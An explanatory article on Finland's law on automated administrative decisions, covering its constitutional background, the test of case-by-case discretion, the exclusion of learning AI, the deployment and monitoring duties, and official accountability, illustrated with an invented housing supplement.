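# Finland's law on automated decision-making in public administration

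## Why Finland needed a law on automated decisions

Since 1 May 2023, Finnish authorities have been allowed to decide administrative matters by computer, with no official checking the result, if they meet conditions that Parliament wrote into two general statutes: the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how authorities handle people's cases, and the Information Management Act, which governs their data and information systems. Authorities had been automating decisions long before then. They were already issuing millions of them when, between 2019 and 2021, a parliamentary committee and Finland's two highest overseers of legality concluded that the legal basis for such decisions was missing or inadequate.

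An automated decision ends the handling of a matter and is produced by data processing without a person checking and approving it. For example, a student applies online for financial aid, the system compares the application with the rules and the registers, and a decision goes out without anyone opening the file. An assisted decision is one that a computer helps to prepare but an official examines and makes. Some systems fetch the data, do the calculation and draft the whole decision with its standard reasons, but the decision is still assisted as long as an official reviews and confirms the draft. Mixed cases, in which an official settles one question that calls for judgement and the system then issues the outcome by itself, count as automated.

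### What authorities had already automated

*Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (Hallitus, 2022), the government bill that led to the law, contains figures collected from the authorities, many of them for 2019. The Tax Administration issued at least 14.5 million automated decisions a year, in a country of about 5.5 million people. About 5 million of these were individuals' annual income tax assessments, 4.8 million set the rate at which tax is withheld from pay, and 1.9 million were property tax assessments. The Tax Administration programmes selection criteria into its system, which sends any case that meets one of them to an official and decides the rest alone.

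Traficom, the Transport and Communications Agency, made nearly 13 million automated decisions a year, mostly vehicle tax charges (7.3 million) and vehicle registration decisions (about 5 million). Customs used rules in its system to handle 91.5 per cent of its 2.3 million customs decisions in 2019. Pension institutions automated only about a fifth of their old-age pension decisions, either because they were more cautious or because their cases were harder.

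Kela, the Social Insurance Institution, had the largest number, with tens of millions of fully automated determinations a year, but about 40 million of these were settlements with pharmacies for reimbursed medicines. If Kela pays what the pharmacy claimed, the customer gets a written decision only if they ask for one, and if Kela refuses any part of the claim, an official writes the decision. The ordinary administrative decisions that the government listed as automated at Kela total about 400,000 a year: 200,000 ending or revising the basic unemployment allowance, 130,000 on student benefits and 70,000 ending general housing allowance. These are a small share of Kela's total, but people's rent and food can depend on them.

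Going back to manual work was hardly feasible because, according to the government, replacing the existing automation in state agencies with officials would have taken thousands of extra person-years every year. Several agencies had also stopped automating anything new because they could not tell what the law required.

### Two gaps in the law

Finland needed a law partly because of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and whoever processes the data, if the person has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable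 safeguards.

Of the exceptions in Article 22, only authorisation by law is of much use to a tax office, since nobody has a contract with the tax office and it cannot make taxation depend on consent. The Employment Fund, however, did rely on explicit consent for monthly payments of its adult education allowance. Finland had no general provision that authorised automated decisions. Article 22 does not specify what the safeguards must be, but the preamble to the GDPR lists a minimum, including telling the person about the processing and letting them obtain human intervention. Finland later tied the right to human intervention to its system of administrative review.

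The other gap was in Finland's own administrative law. Section 2 of the Constitution requires the exercise of public power to be based on an act of Parliament, and section 21 guarantees good administration, including the right to be heard and to receive a reasoned decision. Parliament had written the Administrative Procedure Act for human case handlers, and no general statute had rules on decisions made without one. This gap was wider than the European one because Article 22 protects only natural persons. A company could not invoke it against an automated tax assessment, even though companies have the same right to good administration as individuals. The government pointed to two special provisions on automated decisions, one for certain forestry subsidies and one for deposit guarantee compensation. The forestry provision allowed automated decisions but had no rules on how the authority should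 develop, introduce or supervise the system that made them.

### Official accountability

Most of the constitutional argument concerned section 118 of the Constitution, which makes officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. An official who prepares and presents a matter for decision is also responsible for what a superior decides based on that presentation, unless the presenter records a dissent. If an official's unlawful act or omission violates someone's rights or causes them a loss, that person may demand that the official be punished and may claim damages from the public body or the official. This personal liability, both criminal and civil, is called official accountability (*virkavastuu*).

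Civil liability still works fairly well when decisions are automated. If nobody can trace an error in decision-making to a particular employee, the public body still has to pay, and the government saw no need to change the law on damages. Criminal liability is harder to apply because it attaches only to people, not agencies. A conviction for breach of official duty requires that an official intentionally or negligently broke a duty laid down in provisions or orders. Section 8 of the Constitution also requires the law to define crimes precisely enough for people to foresee what is punishable. Many officials help design, build and maintain an automated decision-making system, but before the reform no statute set out their duties in that work, so a prosecutor would have struggled to show which official had breached which duty.

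### The Constitutional Law Committee's objections

Finland has no constitutional court. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee does much of the work of one by examining bills before Parliament votes on them. The Committee can require a change to a bill's text as a condition for passing it by simple majority. Without the change, the bill would need the much more demanding procedure for constitutional amendments. In 2019 the Committee set such conditions for four bills that would have allowed automated decisions. Two of the bills concerned the Finnish Immigration Service (Migri). All four opinions assess proposed provisions, not decisions that Migri or any other authority had already made.

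The Constitutional Law Committee (Perustuslakivaliokunta) reviewed the first Migri bill in *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 62/2018 vp* (2018), which is numbered by the 2018 parliamentary session but dated 14 February 2019. Section 20 of the bill would have let Migri make any decision in its case management system by automated processing alone, unless the nature or extent of the matter, equal treatment, the best interests of a child or some other special reason required otherwise. The government argued that automation would reduce human error and free staff for cases that need judgement, and that a computer cannot misuse discretion because it cannot leave a provision unapplied.

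The Committee did not object to these aims, but it objected that the provision let Migri choose the cases. It required the section to state more precisely the grounds on which an authority may select matters for automation. On accountability, the government had reasoned that the experts who decide on the system's rules, and can change them, already act under official accountability. The Committee called this indirect accountability and found it insufficient under section 118. It also asked for the Ministry of Justice to study whether the general administrative laws needed new rules. The bill then lapsed with the parliamentary elections.

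Within two weeks the Committee had raised the same objection twice more. In opinion 70/2018 (*Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 70/2018 vp*, 2018), on a new Patient Insurance Act, it held that the law itself must show on what grounds authorities may decide matters automatically. *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 78/2018 vp* (2018), the Committee's opinion on social security and insurance legislation, deals with a clause that would have permitted automated decisions wherever the nature and extent of the matter and the requirements of good administration allowed. The explanatory notes limited this to unambiguous cases that need no judgement on the individual facts, but the clause itself did not. The Committee demanded more precise wording in eighteen separate draft acts, which suggests that legislating sector by sector was leading to many separate provisions on automated decisions.

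In the autumn of 2019 the government tried again to let Migri automate decisions. The Committee's response of 14 November, *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 7/2019 vp* (2019), was its most important. Under section 21 of the new bill, Migri could automate a decision if the Administrative Procedure Act already allowed it to decide the matter without hearing the party, either because it was granting a request that concerned nobody else or because a hearing was "manifestly unnecessary" for some other reason. Migri would have to publish the algorithm that led to the decision, and its director-general would be responsible for the procedure and for each automated decision.

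The Committee based its view of the scope of automation on the right to good administration. It reasoned that handling cases in bulk does not justify lowering the standard, and that the Administrative Procedure Act itself places good administration and legal protection above efficiency. It therefore considered automation unsuited to decisions that require wide discretion. The Committee did not explain where wide discretion begins, and the drafters of the general law faced that question again when they had to write a test of case-by-case discretion. In the Migri bill, the Committee was worried about how cases needing an overall assessment would be handled, for instance of whether an applicant has sufficient means or endangers public order. The government had assured Parliament that an official would always handle such cases, but the assurance was again only in the explanatory notes. The Committee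 said the drafters could either confine automation to granting requests that concern no other party, or define in the section itself the other situations in which Migri has no discretion.

The Committee criticised the clause on the director-general more strongly, calling it only apparent and "artificial". Naming only the head of the agency suggested, contrary to section 118, that nobody else could be accountable. It was also unclear which official acts the director-general would answer for, since the system made each decision without direct human control. This objection seems right in criminal law, because it is difficult to see how a court could convict someone of negligence in a decision they neither made nor knew about.

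The government had treated automated decisions largely as a data protection matter, to be handled by a national provision within the discretion that Article 22 of the GDPR leaves to member states. The Committee rejected this framing. The GDPR is meant to protect personal data, and complying with it does not settle whether an authority respects the principles of good administration, whether people have adequate legal protection, or who is accountable for the use of public power. Those questions arise in much the same form in every branch of government, and the Committee did not think Parliament could resolve them by amending one bill at a time in committee, without proper groundwork. It told the government to refrain from new sector-specific proposals on automated decisions and to start the general study without delay. It considered deleting section 21 the clearest solution for that provision.

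### The Tax Administration and Kela

The earlier objections had concerned decisions that authorities might make in the future. Six days later, on 20 November 2019, the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman found that an automated procedure the Tax Administration was already using was unlawful (EOAK/3379/2018). According to the government's summary, the procedure was not based on appropriate and precise legislation that took account of good administration, legal protection and official accountability. The Deputy Ombudsman also considered that automated tax decisions affect taxpayers in the way Article 22 describes. In a 2022 statement on the draft general law, *Lausuntopyyntö luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*, published by the Parliamentary Ombudsman's office (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia), the Deputy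 Ombudsman recalled having found it regrettable that the Tax Administration had adopted automation so widely without a proper legal inquiry.

The Tax Administration's answer to who was accountable was a "process owner", who had authority under its rules of procedure over nationwide working instructions, the division of work, planning, development and monitoring. The Deputy Ombudsman thought these rules too general to establish a precise responsibility for automated decisions or its extent, and holding a certain post was not enough for criminal liability under section 8 of the Constitution.

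The Chancellor of Justice, the other of the two overseers, investigated Kela on his own initiative and gave his decision on 20 April 2021 (OKV/131/70/2020). Kela had told him that it made some decisions entirely automatically. He found that at least some of these fell under Article 22 and that Kela lacked the legal basis required by both the GDPR and section 80 of the Constitution, under which the principles governing individuals' rights and duties must be laid down in acts of Parliament. Kela maintained that its system documentation and its rules on the division of work always made it possible to identify the unit and the employee responsible. The Chancellor replied that criminal liability requires a causal link between what a person did and what followed. In a model like Kela's, he reasoned, that link could pass through so many fine steps that holding anyone liable would be impossible in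 practice, or at least very unlikely, which would make accountability mostly nominal. He added that a general law might not solve all of Kela's problems.

Another of the Chancellor's decisions (OKV/138/10/2020) concerned a statement on one person's entitlement to unemployment benefit, which an employment office's system had issued automatically. The person was not an unemployed jobseeker and had neither applied for the benefit nor meant to. As far as the Chancellor could tell, the statement did no harm, but no official had been involved who could have noticed that it had no purpose.

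The Ombudsman and the Chancellor can reprimand an official, bring or order a prosecution, and urge an authority or the government to change course, but they are not courts and cannot annul a decision or shut down a system. Tax assessments already made remained in force, and in 2022 the government was still describing the tax office's automated procedure in the present tense. But after their decisions, an authority could no longer assume from the Committee's opinions that the constitutional problem lay only in badly drafted bills.

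### The path to the law

The Ministry of Justice published a preliminary study in February 2020 and a fuller assessment in July, on which it received 65 statements. In January 2021 it appointed a working group to draft general rules. In the group's report, Vainio, Hämäläinen and colleagues (2022) proposed a new chapter 8b for the Administrative Procedure Act, on when an authority may decide a matter automatically. The Ministry of Finance, which is responsible for the legislation on public information systems, set up its own group in the spring of 2021. That group worked on duties of documentation, testing and monitoring, for which officials were meant to be accountable. The Justice group finished in December 2021 without having seen the other group's proposals, and officials in the two ministries had to fit the drafts together afterwards. This division of work between the ministries is one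 reason the rules are now in two statutes.

The government submitted its bill (HE 145/2022) to Parliament in September 2022 and hoped it would take effect at the start of 2023. The bill amended five acts: the Administrative Procedure Act, the Information Management Act, the Act on the Provision of Digital Services, the act on processing personal data in criminal matters and in maintaining national security, and the Code of Real Estate.

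The Constitutional Law Committee commented again in opinion 81/2022 (in Swedish, Grundlagsutskottet's *Utlåtande GrUU 81/2022 rd*, 2022). It broadly accepted the government's constitutional reasoning on the Administrative Procedure Act but wanted some of the wording re-examined. It found the changes to the Information Management Act so unclear, including on who would be accountable, that the bill could go through the ordinary legislative procedure only if they were clarified. The Administration Committee, which handled the bill, rewrote parts of it. Parliament adopted the law on 23 February 2023, and it entered into force on 1 May.

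## Deciding which matters may be automated

Section 53e of the Administrative Procedure Act permits automated decisions but does not require them. An authority may decide a matter automatically if the matter contains no facts that call for case-by-case discretion, or if an official or another case handler has already assessed the facts that do. Either way, the decision must follow processing rules that a person has written in advance. This is the version Parliament adopted, as recorded in *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp*, and it differs in one important respect from the government's proposal.

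An authority that automates decisions must meet these conditions as well as its other legal duties, including investigating the case properly, hearing the party and giving reasons. The test of discretion and the requirement that decisions follow processing rules applied to all systems from 1 May 2023, when the law took effect. Systems already running on that date had 18 months to comply with some of the other new provisions.

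Finland's law gives a general permission for automated decisions, subject to conditions. Sweden's administrative procedure act of 2018 allows decisions to be made by officials or automatically, and sets no limits of its own. Germany's federal act permits an automated decision only where another statute specifically allows it and the authority has no discretion. The Finnish government argued in its bill that an unconditional permission would not meet the Constitutional Law Committee's demand for precision, and that with a list of permitted matters, Parliament would have to amend the law whenever an authority wanted to automate something new.

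### Is it a decision, and has a person examined it?

The section covers only decisions that conclude a matter and settle someone's benefit, right or duty, such as granting a student benefit, assessing a tax or issuing a driving licence. It applies to decisions about companies as well as individuals, and it binds insurers and other private bodies when they carry out public administrative tasks. Correcting an error in an earlier decision or deciding that a matter has lapsed can also qualify, but deciding a request for administrative review cannot.

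Providing a public service is usually not a decision in this sense. Register entries are harder to classify, because an entry may decide a person's legal position or merely carry out a decision an authority has already made. In its report on the bill, *Valiokunnan mietintö HaVM 39/2022 vp*, the Administration Committee (Hallintovaliokunta) left authorities to work this out from general administrative law. An earlier draft, which the Ministry of Justice sent out for comment in the summer of 2021, would also have covered case preparation and services with significant effects on people. Respondents found it vague, and some authorities could not tell which of their activities it would cover.

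A matter cannot be automated if the law requires one official to present it and another to decide it, because that procedure needs two accountable people. A computer may still help the presenter.

A decision is still automated if an employee approves it only as a formality, so an authority cannot avoid the conditions by having someone click "approve" on a stream of finished decisions. According to the Finnish Government (Hallitus), the person approving a decision must go through its content and check that it is correct, with the care that the Constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act demand of any official. European data protection authorities had already interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR in the same way, holding that routinely applying a computer's output without any real influence on the result does not count as human involvement.

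This test is sensible but hard to apply from outside, because the files will look alike whether or not an official read the drafts before approving them. The time available for each case, and how often officials change a draft, would be better evidence than the approval itself.

### Case-by-case discretion and typical cases

The main task is to separate the facts that need individual judgement from those that do not. The government did this by looking for typical cases (*tyyppitapaukset*), which are matters that recur with the same essential features and that the authority believes it should always decide by the same rule.

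Typical cases are easiest to identify when the statute itself defines them. If a permit depends on a few unambiguous conditions and no overall assessment, an official has nothing to weigh. More often the statute uses a broad term, and the authority must decide in advance how to interpret it for a defined group of cases. Typical cases can exist even where the law leaves much open to interpretation. The bill's example is motor liability insurance, where compensation rests on the general law of damages, but insurers have a settled practice of resolving claims with certain features in the same way. A numerical threshold can also define a typical case, for instance if the authority treats income above a certain sum as always meeting a statutory condition in a certain kind of situation.

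Procedural law can also affect which matters may be automated. A provision in Finland's tax procedure act lets the Tax Administration select which returns to examine closely. This narrows its duty to investigate and so reduces the number of points on which an official must exercise judgement.

In all but the simplest of these cases, somebody has exercised judgement once, when writing the rule, instead of each time an application arrives. This can make treatment more equal, because every applicant gets the same interpretation, but a mistaken interpretation then affects everyone in the group. The government therefore required an acceptable legal ground for every rule, including the rules that select which cases to automate. A pattern in past decisions is not a sufficient ground if it is discriminatory or contrary to the statute. The Administration Committee added that an authority must take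 account of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child when it considers automating matters that concern children.

To see how the test divides cases, suppose an act grants a housing supplement to anyone whose monthly income, after deducting the cost of necessary travel to work, is at most €1,400. The authority may also pay the supplement to someone above the limit if refusing it would be unreasonable in that person's circumstances.

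Anna earns €1,150 according to the incomes register and claims no deduction. The system compares the two figures and grants the supplement without anyone opening her file, so the decision is automated.

Bertil earns €1,600 and says he supports a seriously ill brother. Whether a refusal would be unreasonable depends on his situation as a whole, so under the rules, the application goes to an official. If a computer helps to prepare the decision, it is an assisted decision.

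Carita earns €1,500 and claims €140 for driving to work, because no bus runs before her early shift. An official assesses only whether the driving is necessary and enters "yes". The system deducts the €140, calculates that the remaining €1,360 is below the limit and issues the decision without further checking. The decision is automated even though a person worked on it, and section 53e allows this because the official has assessed the only fact that required discretion.

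Carita's case resembles the government's own example of a tax deduction, in which a tax official evaluates the taxpayer's reasons and the system does the rest. The government added that a decision is not automated if the handler carries out all of the final legal reasoning. The difference between Bertil's case and Carita's is therefore smaller than it looks. An official who knows that "yes" means a grant has come close to deciding the case, so whether the decision counts as automated depends largely on how many other conditions the system still has to apply.

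### Who judges whether discretion is needed?

The government's bill would have let an authority automate a matter if it contained no facts that, "according to the authority's prior assessment", would require case-by-case discretion. The Constitutional Law Committee (Grundlagsutskottet) objected to this wording in January 2023. Read literally, it made an automated decision lawful as long as the authority had concluded beforehand that no discretion was needed, regardless of whether the matter really involved discretion, or how much.

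Officials explained that they had only wanted to stress the need for a prior assessment. The Administration Committee kept the assessment but made it one of the things on which the authority must base its processing rules. Under the adopted text, the matter itself must not involve facts that require case-by-case discretion.

Under the bill, an authority that wrongly classified a matter could have cited its own assessment as the legal basis for automating it. Under the Act, a court or an overseer of legality can find that the assessment was wrong and that the authority therefore had no power to automate the decision. The Act is also stricter than the Committee's 2019 opinion, which ruled out automation only where the decision-maker needs wide discretion. Section 53e rules it out even where the discretion is narrow, unless a person has exercised that discretion first.

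The Administrative Procedure Act requires official acts to be proportionate to their aim. The Constitutional Law Committee warned that, depending on the wording of the applicable statute, this principle can require an assessment of the particular situation even where the application of the law seems very clear. This warning is in tension with the idea of typical cases. For example, another applicant for the invented supplement might earn €1,410 and say nothing about hardship. That income would lead to a refusal, but the act governing the supplement contains an exception for unreasonable results. Before automating such refusals, the authority would have to satisfy itself that it may treat an applicant's silence about hardship as enough to rule out the exception. Automating the grants and sending the refusals to officials would be safer, though the Act does not require this division.

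An earlier draft of the law, which the ministries sent out for comment in 2022, expressly banned automated decisions on punitive administrative sanctions and on administrative complaints, in which a person asks an authority to look into official conduct. The government removed both bans after the consultation. It reasoned that setting a sanction often requires weighing whether it is proportionate, which is case-by-case discretion, so the general test already keeps such cases with officials. Authorities can still automate a formulaic penalty if the law fixes its grounds and amount precisely and the breach is simple to prove. Complaints did not need a ban either, because the Act requires a route to review and the outcome of a complaint cannot be appealed.

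The reasoning on sanctions holds only if authorities apply the general test correctly. A ban on automating sanctions would have been cruder, but it would have left authorities less room to treat a penalty as formulaic when it isn't.

### Processing rules and learning AI

Under the Information Management Act's definition of processing rules, a person must write the rules in advance. This requirement keeps a large part of artificial intelligence out of decision-making, although the definition does not mention AI.

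In a rule-based system, a person writes a rule, for example that income above a certain figure leads to a refusal, and the program applies it. In a learning system, developers choose the training data and the objective, and training adjusts numerical parameters until the model's outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes the resulting criteria or, often, can state them in full. The government concluded that the requirement of processing rules excludes techniques that rely on probabilities instead of rules, and the Administration Committee agreed that it rules out learning AI in practice. Freezing the model after training would not meet the requirement, because the parameters would still not be rules that a person had drawn up.

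An analyst could presumably use machine learning to find patterns in past decisions and then write a rule based on them. The rule would meet the definition if it had its own legal basis, but a correlation would not count as one.

Under section 53e, AI may still summarise an application, search case law or draft a decision, provided that an official then examines and makes the decision. Chapter 8b does not regulate the earlier stages of a case, so a learning system can influence which applicants an official questions even though it is not allowed to refuse a benefit. The Constitutional Law Committee pointed out that authorities already use automation to select cases for human handling and that profiling can lead them to treat some cases differently. It asked whether those stages also needed general rules. The Administration Committee knew of no urgent need but thought the matter worth assessing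 at a suitable time.

The consultation on the draft drew 100 statements, and respondents were divided on AI. Some welcomed its exclusion, while others thought that the law should not rule AI out directly or that the government should at least study its use. Respondents generally wanted legislation that would last. The legal case for exclusion rests on two constitutional requirements. Public authorities must be able to trace their decisions to the law, which is difficult if nobody can state the criteria. Officials must also answer for their acts, and it is hard to hold them responsible for criteria that nobody wrote. France's Constitutional Council has similarly held that authorities may not use software that keeps revising its own rules outside human control. The Finnish rule also excludes models that no longer change.

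The main argument against the exclusion is that it classifies systems by technique rather than by the harm they could do. An error in a simple written rule can do serious harm, while a learning system might do little in a minor matter that officials can easily correct. Canada's federal directive instead grades systems by risk, allowing AI techniques but requiring a person to make the final decision at the higher risk levels. Austria has moved further from the Finnish position. *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Austrian National Council passed an amendment on 23 September 2026 allowing authorities to issue fully automated written decisions, using either rules or AI.

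EU law does not seem to require the Finnish choice, but it makes deciding harder to distinguish from assisting. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 on a German credit agency that scored how likely people were to repay their debts. It held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on it. Suppose a Finnish authority used a learning model to score benefit applications and its officials nearly always followed the score. On the Court's reasoning, the scoring could itself need authorisation in law, and section 53e would not provide it, because no person had written the rules behind the score. Authorities therefore have a second reason to make sure that their officials really examine what a computer suggests.

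The EU was still negotiating its AI Act when the Administration Committee reported, and the Committee wrote that the Act's effect on administrative cases should be assessed if it was adopted. The EU adopted it in 2024. Under the Act's preamble, systems that only execute rules defined by people are not AI systems, and this description is close to the Finnish definition of processing rules. Most systems that satisfy section 53e are therefore probably not AI systems under EU law. The AI Act mostly governs systems that advise officials, rather than the systems that decide cases under the Finnish chapter. A learning system that helps officials assess eligibility for essential public benefits, for example, is an AI system, and the Act generally classes it as high-risk.

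### Uses and proposals in 2026

Section 53e does not list the matters that may be automated. Each authority must publish its deployment decisions on its website, and these show what it automates. The Legal Register Centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus) automates decisions in some of its services and uses both routes that section 53e allows, as its page *Automated decision-making* explains.

Parliament and the government also had to adjust special legislation for the largest users of automated decision-making. An amendment to the Code of Real Estate was meant to let the National Land Survey keep automating land registration decisions, while a registration lawyer must decide any matter that is extensive, open to interpretation or otherwise difficult. For taxation and customs, the Finnish government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle automaattista päätöksentekoa verotus- ja tulliasioissa koskevaksi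 lainsäädännöksi* proposed amending eleven acts, departing in some respects from the general rules. Automation in these areas would still be possible only under the conditions in the Administrative Procedure Act.

Automation is also spreading into areas that section 53e may not reach. A draft bill would let the wellbeing services counties, which run Finland's public health care, use automation to assess whether patients need care and how urgently. Demokraatti's *Lakineuvostolta kritiikkiä hoitotarpeen arvioinnin automatisoinnille* (2026) reported in July that patients would always keep the right to an assessment by a health care professional. The council that reviews the quality of government bills wanted a closer analysis of how errors could affect patients' safety and legal protection. Assessing the need for care looks more like part of a service than a decision that ends an administrative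 matter. If so, the bill would permit automation separately from section 53e, without widening that section.

In September 2026 *Helsingin Sanomat* reported that the municipality of Humppila was using AI for tasks previously done by its administrative director and technical director. Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman Susanna Lindroos-Hovinheimo, who as a professor had given evidence to the Constitutional Law Committee on the 2022 bill, then opened an inquiry on her own initiative. According to Demokraatti's *Tutkinta käyntiin* (2026), she wants to know what tasks the municipality gives to AI and who is accountable for the resulting decisions, but she does not suspect misconduct. If the AI only prepares matters that an official then examines and decides, section 53e does not prevent this. If the AI decides them, the municipality would have to show that it follows rules written by a person, which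 would be hard to show for a learning system.

The Confederation of Finnish Industries (EK) made the most ambitious proposal in October 2026, when it called for a change to the Constitution. Demokraatti's *EK* (2026) describes the current law as forbidding AI to make even pre-programmed routine decisions. That is wrong if it means automation in general, since section 53e allows such decisions. EK's complaint is more convincing as an objection to the exclusion of learning systems. EK wants to spread supervision and responsibility more widely among senior officials and organisations, and it expects freer use of AI to raise productivity. A month later, however, Demokraatti's *Tekoäly ei ole oikotie säästöihin* (2026) covered a Demos Helsinki study that found no quick savings.

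EK was probably right to focus on the Constitution. Parliament could delete the requirement of human-written rules from section 53e by an ordinary amendment, but officials would remain personally accountable under section 118 of the Constitution. Anyone proposing a bill to let a learning system decide would therefore have to explain which official answers for criteria that no official wrote.

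## Putting an automated procedure into service

Once an authority has concluded that it may automate a matter, chapter 6a of the Information Management Act, as Parliament (Eduskunta) adopted it, requires the authority to allocate responsibilities, document its processing rules, check that the procedure follows them and make a formal decision before starting. The authority must then publish that decision, monitor the results and keep records for years. According to the Administration Committee (Hallintovaliokunta), the chapter does not regulate how authorities buy or develop information systems, or what technical features those systems must have. Universities and the private bodies that section 53e binds must also follow the chapter.

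The invented housing supplement from the previous section, which has an income limit of €1,400 after necessary travel costs, can show how the steps fit together. Suppose the authority wants the system to grant the supplement to applicants within the limit, once an official has assessed any travel costs. Applications that the system cannot grant will go to an official.

### Documenting the rules

Under section 28a, the authority must record how it divides the chapter's duties among the people responsible for them. It does not need a separate document if its rules of procedure already do this. The authority must also document its processing rules clearly and completely enough to show that they are lawful. In particular, the documentation must explain how the procedure avoids discrimination, how the authority investigates the matter and hears the party, and how the decision gives reasons or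 why it may omit them.

For the supplement, the authority would have to explain why the incomes register is a good enough source, when applicants can comment on the figure, and which standard reasons go into which decision. If the system took income data only from the Finnish register, everyone with earnings from abroad would wait in the slower manual queue, and the authority would need an acceptable ground for that difference to meet the non-discrimination requirement.

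Each document must show who approved it and when. The approver must check that its content is lawful under the general administrative acts, data protection law and the legislation of the sector concerned. A supplier may write part of the documentation, for example in the system's manuals, but the approver must still check it.

These documents show how the authority understood the law when it wrote the rules. They also reveal some mistakes. If the rules told the system to deduct whatever travel costs an applicant claimed, a lawyer could compare them with the act and see that they left out the word "necessary", and with it the official's assessment of whether the costs were necessary.

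### Checking the procedure and its data

Before launch, and whenever it later changes the procedure, the authority must make sure that the procedure matches the documentation (section 28b). It can choose how to do this, but it must name a person responsible for this quality assurance and record the main measures, such as test plans and a summary of the results. It must also make sure that the letters the system generates use good language, which in Finnish administrative law means proper, clear and comprehensible.

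The check can show only whether the system does what the documents describe. If a programmer typed the limit as €1,040 instead of €1,400, a few test applications with incomes between the two figures would expose the error. The same tests would not catch the mistake about travel costs, because the system would match its documentation.

A correct rule can still give a wrong result if the data are out of date, for example if it uses last year's income. Section 28f therefore requires the authority to ensure, on the basis of a risk assessment, that suitable technical measures keep the data current and accurate. The government's examples of such measures were taking data from a source with recognised public reliability and cross-checking one set of data against another.

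### The deployment decision

The authority can now make its deployment decision. Section 28d lists five things that the decision must contain, and the supplement's authority might fill them in like this:

| Required content | The invented supplement |
|---|---|
| Reasons, showing the conditions for deployment and the provisions applied | Section 53e allows the procedure because income and limit are both figures and an official assesses travel costs |
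| List of the documents on which the decision is based | Processing rules, results of the quality checks, plan for monitoring |
| Planned start date and date of the decision | 1 April 2027; 3 March 2027 |
| The decision-maker | The head of the benefits department |
| Contact details for further information | The benefits department's telephone number |

Section 28e requires the authority to publish the current deployment decision on its website. The authority must also explain there that it decides matters automatically and on what grounds, along with anything else important for its customers' rights. The notice sent to each individual shows where to find the deployment decision.

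An outsider reading the decision in the table would learn that the procedure exists, what legal basis the authority claims for it and who approved its use. The section does not require the decision to include the rules themselves, the number of cases, the share of decisions that turn out to be wrong or the names of the people responsible for checking and monitoring the procedure. An authority could therefore meet all five requirements on a single page and leave readers unable to judge whether its rules are right. How much more they learn depends on how much detail the authority gives under its separate duty to explain.

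The list of documents is probably the most useful item, because it tells people what to ask for. The Constitutional Law Committee (Grundlagsutskottet) had earlier wanted the code or algorithm behind automated decisions to be public in a form that people can understand. In 2023 it accepted the publicity rules, noting that the Constitution gives everyone a right of access to such a decision and its related documents. Secrecy can limit that right, for instance where a document reveals the thresholds that trigger an inspection. Authorities need to publish only the deployment decision currently in force, so someone disputing a decision made under an earlier version may have to request that version.

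A change to the procedure requires a new deployment decision if the authority has to reassess the conditions for using it. This happens, for example, when the authority changes how it hears people or gives reasons, or when the law changes. Annual index adjustments and repairs of technical faults do not require a new decision. The supplement's authority could therefore raise the limit in line with an index without a new decision, but it would need one before it started automating refusals.

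### Monitoring, errors and records

Section 28c requires the authority to monitor the quality and correctness of its automated decisions after launch and to manage the risks. It must name a person responsible for monitoring and for handling errors. If it finds an error that could affect the content of decisions, it must act without delay and record the error, its effects and how it responded. It may need to ask the supplier to repair a technical fault. A substantive error may require it to rewrite the rules, update the documentation or make a new deployment decision. Other provisions govern how decisions already issued are corrected.

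Complaints reveal some errors. Someone earning €1,200 would have reason to complain about the mistyped limit, because they would wait for an official when the system should have granted the supplement at once. The mistaken travel rule would pay people who were not entitled, and they would have little reason to object until the authority asked for the money back. The University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* criticises the development of automated decision-making for leaving out the citizen's perspective. Complaints are also a poor form of quality control because they miss most mistakes in the applicant's favour. Regularly checking a sample of decisions, including grants, would find more of these mistakes, but section 28c does not specify how many decisions an authority must check.

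To allow later investigation, the authority must keep the approved documentation and the deployment decision for at least five years, counted from the start of the calendar year after it withdraws the procedure. If it withdrew the supplement's procedure in June 2030, it would have to keep them until at least the end of 2035. For each decision, it must also be able to show for at least five years which processing rules the system applied and at which stages a person took part. An authority that cannot reconstruct a case during that period has broken the Act, even if the decision was correct.

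### Who answers for an error?

In the Kela case, the Chancellor of Justice had worried that the link between an official's act and its consequences could disappear in a long chain of small steps. The government responded by making the steps themselves official duties. A prosecutor would have to show that someone had intentionally or negligently failed in their own duty, rather than that a particular official had made a particular wrong decision. The breach would also have to be more than minor when judged as a whole, including the harm it did.

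The chapter identifies who approved the documents, who is responsible for quality assurance, who is responsible for monitoring and errors, and who made the deployment decision. Some people who work for a public body have an ordinary employment contract and are not officials, and only some of the offences in office in Finland's Criminal Code normally apply to them. When they carry out duties under the chapter, section 28g makes them criminally accountable in the same way as officials, except that a court cannot sentence them to removal from office.

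This works reasonably well for the supplement. Investigators can trace the mistake about travel costs to whoever approved the rules, and the mistyped limit to the person responsible for quality assurance. If the incomes register started delivering data late during the second year, they would ask what the person in charge of monitoring had done about it. In each case they can question someone, and the records show what information that person had.

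A conviction is much less certain. An approver might read hundreds of pages with reasonable care and still overlook a missing word. Several people might each do their own job adequately, with the fault arising from how their work combined. Nobody would be criminally liable in these cases, although the public body could still have to pay damages. The chapter therefore addresses the Chancellor's worry where someone has neglected an identifiable duty, but not where a bad decision results from many small, excusable mistakes. It is still a better model than the director-general clause in the 2019 Migri bill, because it attaches responsibility to work that people actually do. Parliament shortened the Act's description of that work, and how well the chapter functions depends on how precise that description is.

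### How Parliament rewrote the chapter

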